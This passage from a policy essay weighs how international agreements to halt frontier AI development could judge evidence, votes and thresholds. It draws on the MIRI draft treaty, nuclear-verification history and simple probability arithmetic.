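Their agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The European Union and India could just about meet both conditions alone. Members would restrict trade in AI with outsiders and agree on redlines for AI research. If anyone crossed a redline, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then sanctions and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence.

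For verification, the authors suggest borrowing a framework such as Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft, which cover training, chips and research. Those articles don't include the ones on intelligence, inspections of suspect sites and disputes. In their summary, the authors do not explain who would decide whether someone had crossed a redline, or by what majority. Article IV would also need rewriting for a coalition that began without American or Chinese inspectors.

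| | Draft led by the United States and China | Draft begun by middle powers |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies evidence | Members' intelligence services, declarations, inspections, whistleblowers | Not specified in the summary |
| Who judges it | The technical body, subject to a veto by either Council member | Not specified in the summary |
| Who votes | The United States and China, by consensus | Not specified, but all members apply the penalties |
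| What other states get | A right to complain and request inspections, perhaps summaries of tests | Shared penalties and shared retaliation if they join, trade restrictions if they do not |

The middle-power coalition might depend on great-power evidence even more than the Council would. The laboratories it most needed to watch would be in the United States and China, whose governments would have little reason to help. Apart from whistleblowers, its best sources might be Chinese intelligence on American laboratories and the CIA on Chinese ones.

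Middle powers have shown they can agree on a text without the superpowers. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that 40 states endorsed the latest document from a series of summits on military AI, though neither the United States nor China did. But endorsing that document did not oblige anyone to impose sanctions. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht writes that one plan for a middle-power coalition has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". The United States or China could offer those rewards to one member at a time.

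### Three meanings of "partisan"

A critic who calls a halt decision partisan may mean that somebody selected the evidence, that the votes followed alliances, or that the result favours the state that supplied the evidence. A decision can have any one of these faults without the other two.

Great-power evidence is almost always selective. Intelligence services mostly watch adversaries, and the American government publishes detailed scores for Chinese models, while Chinese testers cannot access the best American ones. But selective evidence can still be true. The building at Dair Alzour was a reactor, even though Israel and the United States chose when to tell the IAEA about it.

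Selective evidence also matters less for a halt that binds everyone than for a penalty on one country. Suppose American testers showed that a Chinese model could break into well-defended networks. American companies would have to stop training too, and since their models have usually been some months ahead, one of those models could probably already do the same.

That lead also creates a problem of timing. A leading state could keep quiet when its own laboratory crossed the line and speak up only when its rival's did, stopping the rival just before it caught up. The parties could make this harder by testing every model above a certain size, whether or not anyone had accused its developer.

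People often complain that votes on the IAEA's Board follow alliances, and AI could strengthen this tendency. Chatham House describes a scenario in which states commit fully to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. A government whose hospitals and tax office ran on American models would think hard before voting against the United States, especially after the order of June 2026.

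Allies may vote alike because they have seen the same briefings or face the same threat. They also sometimes disagree, as NATO members did over whether Russia would invade Ukraine.

It is hardest to say whether a halt would favour the source state. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep using existing models and would not have to share them. Brazil could not normally train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, and the draft also bans research that would let Brazil achieve more with less computing. Countries that already had strong models would keep an advantage that others could not legally match. States without nuclear weapons have long made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

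But a halt also binds the leading country, which has the most training to stop. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own plan. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead that short matters much more to a country that expects to build on it than to one that has agreed to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models the choices of rival superpowers and finds that a moratorium is not necessarily against a state's self-interest. If so, a leader might support a halt because it feared the technology, and its support would not prove that it was trying to hold others back.

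Refusing to support a halt also favours one side. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers what happens if a large enough lead in AI could become permanent. The country behind might welcome monitoring that warned it of a rival's progress, but the leader would have little reason to take part. A vote against a halt would then help the leader. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that middle powers, including Europe and Japan, are at high risk of falling irretrievably behind, so they cannot assume that abstaining is neutral. A delegate who wants to avoid taking sides could ask how she would vote if the same test scores came from the other superpower's laboratory.

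### Why many votes may add little

A large majority looks reassuring, but that depends on how the voters reached their opinions. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority of independent judges is right. For fifteen judges who are each right 70% of the time, the chance is the sum, for every *k* from 8 to 15, of:

(number of ways to choose *k* judges from 15) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁵⁻ᵏ

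If fifteen voters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 95% of the time. If all fifteen follow one source that is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time, and adding voters doesn't change that. When voters rely partly on a shared source and partly on their own judgment, the figure is closer to 70% than one might expect.

| How fifteen states decide | Chance that the majority is right |
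|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 95% |
| Three blocs of five each follow a separate source | 78% |
| Seven follow one source and eight judge independently | 72% |
| All follow one source | 70% |

The 72% is surprisingly low, given that more than half of those states judge the evidence independently. But when the source is wrong, its seven followers are all wrong together, and the other eight states must all be right to outvote them, which happens only about 6% of the time. If the seven counted as one vote, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

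No treaty will deny six governments their votes for trusting an ally, but the parties could require each state to declare before the vote whether it relied on its own tests, an ally's briefing or published scores. Some would exaggerate their independence, but anyone reading the declarations could at least see that a majority of twelve relied on two sets of tests.

Fifteen careful readers of the same dossier can catch one another's mistakes, but not an error in the dossier itself. And if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of fifteen is right just 21% of the time, even when they judge independently. Polling more experts would not have helped much in the winter of 2021–22, when most of them thought Russia had too much to lose from a full invasion of Ukraine.

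### How likely is likely enough?

States must also decide how sure they need to be before they halt anything. Acting makes sense when the expected cost of missing a real danger exceeds the expected cost of a needless halt:

probability of danger × cost of missing it > probability of no danger × cost of a needless halt

If missing a real danger does nine times as much harm as a needless halt, a state should halt whenever the probability of danger is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold is 25% if the ratio is three to one, and 50% if the harms are equal.

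In the first section's worked example, a report from an interested source raised the probability of a crossing to 25%. On that evidence, a government with a ratio of nine to one should vote for a halt, while one with a ratio of two to one should vote against it, since its threshold is 33%. The two governments could agree completely about the evidence and still vote differently without either being partisan.

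Governments have good reasons to set different ratios. The United States and China would lose more from a needless halt than most countries because they do most of the training. The Netherlands makes the machines for producing advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of the chips, so a halt would hurt their exports. India or France might have to give up hope of building a competitive laboratory.

In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht argues that countries without frontier models will by default bear all the risks of AI and get very few of the benefits. That suggests a high ratio and a low threshold. But many of those countries also hope that foreign AI will make them richer. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) says that suppliers can exploit these countries if they adopt American or Chinese systems, but that the countries may fall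 behind economically and militarily if they hold back. A government that feared the suppliers more would lose less from a halt than one counting on cheap foreign models.

Beliefs about the danger matter most. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Somebody who considers extinction a thousand times worse than a needless halt should support a halt when the chance of extinction is about 0.1%. This follows from the arithmetic, but at that threshold almost any accusation would justify a halt, so a source state could stop its rivals with very thin evidence.

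Experts cannot settle the ratio by running more tests. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismological findings. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

The parties to a halt agreement could agree on a threshold before anyone knew whose laboratory would be the first case. That would stop them from demanding near-certainty against a friend and only suspicion against an enemy. But an official who knew the threshold was 10% could still nudge an estimate of 9% up to 11%.

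### Requiring rivals to agree

If Washington and Beijing both said a model was too dangerous, most other governments would believe them, since each usually has a reason to dispute the other's claims. The Council in the MIRI draft relies on this.

Past cases suggest that the rule would prevent false findings but also block many true ones. France and Russia refused to endorse an American claim that proved false in 2003, but Russia and China also opposed a finding about Syria in 2011 that proved true. Russia itself was accused in the winter of 2021–22, and China was accused of secret nuclear testing in 2026. Great powers agree more readily when the accused is not one of them. In 2006, the Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test. But the laboratory most likely to reach a dangerous level of AI is in the United States or China.

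The rivals may also assess the danger differently. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes it as plausible that one of the two will be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone while the other is less sure. Consensus would then depend on the less worried government.

The opposite failure is collusion. Washington and Beijing could agree that nothing was wrong because both wanted to continue, or agree that there was a danger mainly because a halt would keep India and Europe from catching up. The MIRI draft would make this easy because it lets the technical body exempt activities that its director-general considers safe, even from the limit on the largest training runs. The Council appoints the director-general, can dismiss him and can veto any exemption. Washington and Beijing could therefore let each other's exemptions stand while vetoing those of other countries.

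Collusion can begin without bad motives. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and companies would join partly to avoid being shut out of lucrative markets. This might well reduce the risk of war, but the members would also control which products everyone else could sell.

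An outsider could not detect collusion from the vote, because the vote would be unanimous. The pattern of exemptions would reveal more, as would limits set just below what a third country was about to achieve. The MIRI draft already allows the Council to invite other members and show them sensitive evidence. Making that invitation a right for a few elected states would be a small concession by the great powers, and it would let those states observe the Council's deliberations. The elected states could not overrule the Council. They might also be allies of one side, so they should include some that are close to neither.

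### Retesting by a shared body

The IAEA's work on Iraq is the best argument for retesting. Its inspectors needed about three months to reject the American claim about the aluminium tubes. They were right, but the war began anyway, so a retest offers protection only if the agreement forbids members from acting until the retest is complete.

Retesting fails most obviously when testers cannot get access. Inspectors reached Dair Alzour nine months after the bombing, and in June 2026 the foreign partners who might have checked Amazon's claim lost access to the model the day the order arrived. A halt agreement could treat refusing access as a breach, but the accused state may have a legitimate reason. Iran had one for at least some delay after the United States and Israel bombed its plants.

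A retest can also come too late. Daley points out that if monitors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they provide "information, not a warning". The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 about three months after its release. At that pace, other governments would get the results of a retest only after the model had already affected them.

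The shared body may also fail to win trust. Daley suggests that tests should come with disclosed funding, independent replication and published margins of error, and that a jointly trusted panel should handle secret material and release its conclusions but not its methods. He admits that this does not work if the parties distrust the panel. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would run the tests, but its head would owe the job to the two governments with the most at stake. Other members would find a panel more convincing if they helped choose it, but Washington and Beijing might find it less acceptable for the same reason.

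### Requiring independent sources

Requiring at least two independent sources for a finding helps with the problem of Curveball only if someone with access to the original reports traces each one to its origin. Powell's claim about mobile laboratories had four sources on paper, so it would have appeared to meet the rule. The shared body could do this tracing and publish only the number of separate sources, though intelligence services might refuse to show it their files.

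The rule would also block some true warnings. Before the invasion of Ukraine, France and Germany could not confirm what the Americans said about Putin's intentions, and a strict rule would have allowed them to ignore it.

Suppose each of two independent sources would report a crossing 90% of the time when one has happened and 30% of the time when none has. Requiring reports from both cuts the false alarm rate from 30% to 9%, but raises the share of real crossings missed from 10% to 19%. A government that fears a needless halt will like this rule, while one that thinks a missed danger would be catastrophic may not.

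Opponents of any halt could also exploit the rule. Daley warns that some technical demands are "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Someone can always object that two laboratories used the same software or hired from the same universities, and the objection will often be partly true, since the American and British AI institutes share testing software. The parties would need to define independence in advance, for example as separate access to the model, separate questions and separate staff. Even then, a closed model's owner could defeat the rule by admitting only one tester.

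### Halts that expire

Under the MIRI draft, the director-general could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. A conditional halt could work the same way. Other states would then have to accept the source state's claims unverified for only a month, during which testers could check them.

A short halt is also easier to justify. If wrongly failing to halt does nine times as much harm as a needless open-ended halt, halting is justified once the accusation is at least 10% likely to be true. If a needless thirty-day halt does only a tenth as much harm as an open-ended one, the ratio becomes ninety to one and the threshold falls to about 1%. This assumes that a month is long enough to learn something. Detecting xenon from North Korea's 2013 test took 55 days, and the accused could use the month to delete files or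 refuse to cooperate until the halt expired.

A government could misuse short halts by timing one to spoil a rival's launch and letting it lapse before anybody asked for proof. The American order of June 2026 shows that an expiry date alone does little to prevent this. Its controls lasted 18 days, so a thirty-day limit would never have forced officials to defend them. The agreement would need to require a full account of the evidence after every halt, including those that nobody tried to extend.

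If the members cannot agree, the emergency limits in the MIRI draft lapse, so either great power can end them by withholding its approval. The UN sanctions that returned against Iran in September 2025 had the opposite default. They were set to return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return. A halt with that default would survive the objections of the state whose laboratory had caused it, but a single great power could also keep a mistaken halt in force indefinitely.
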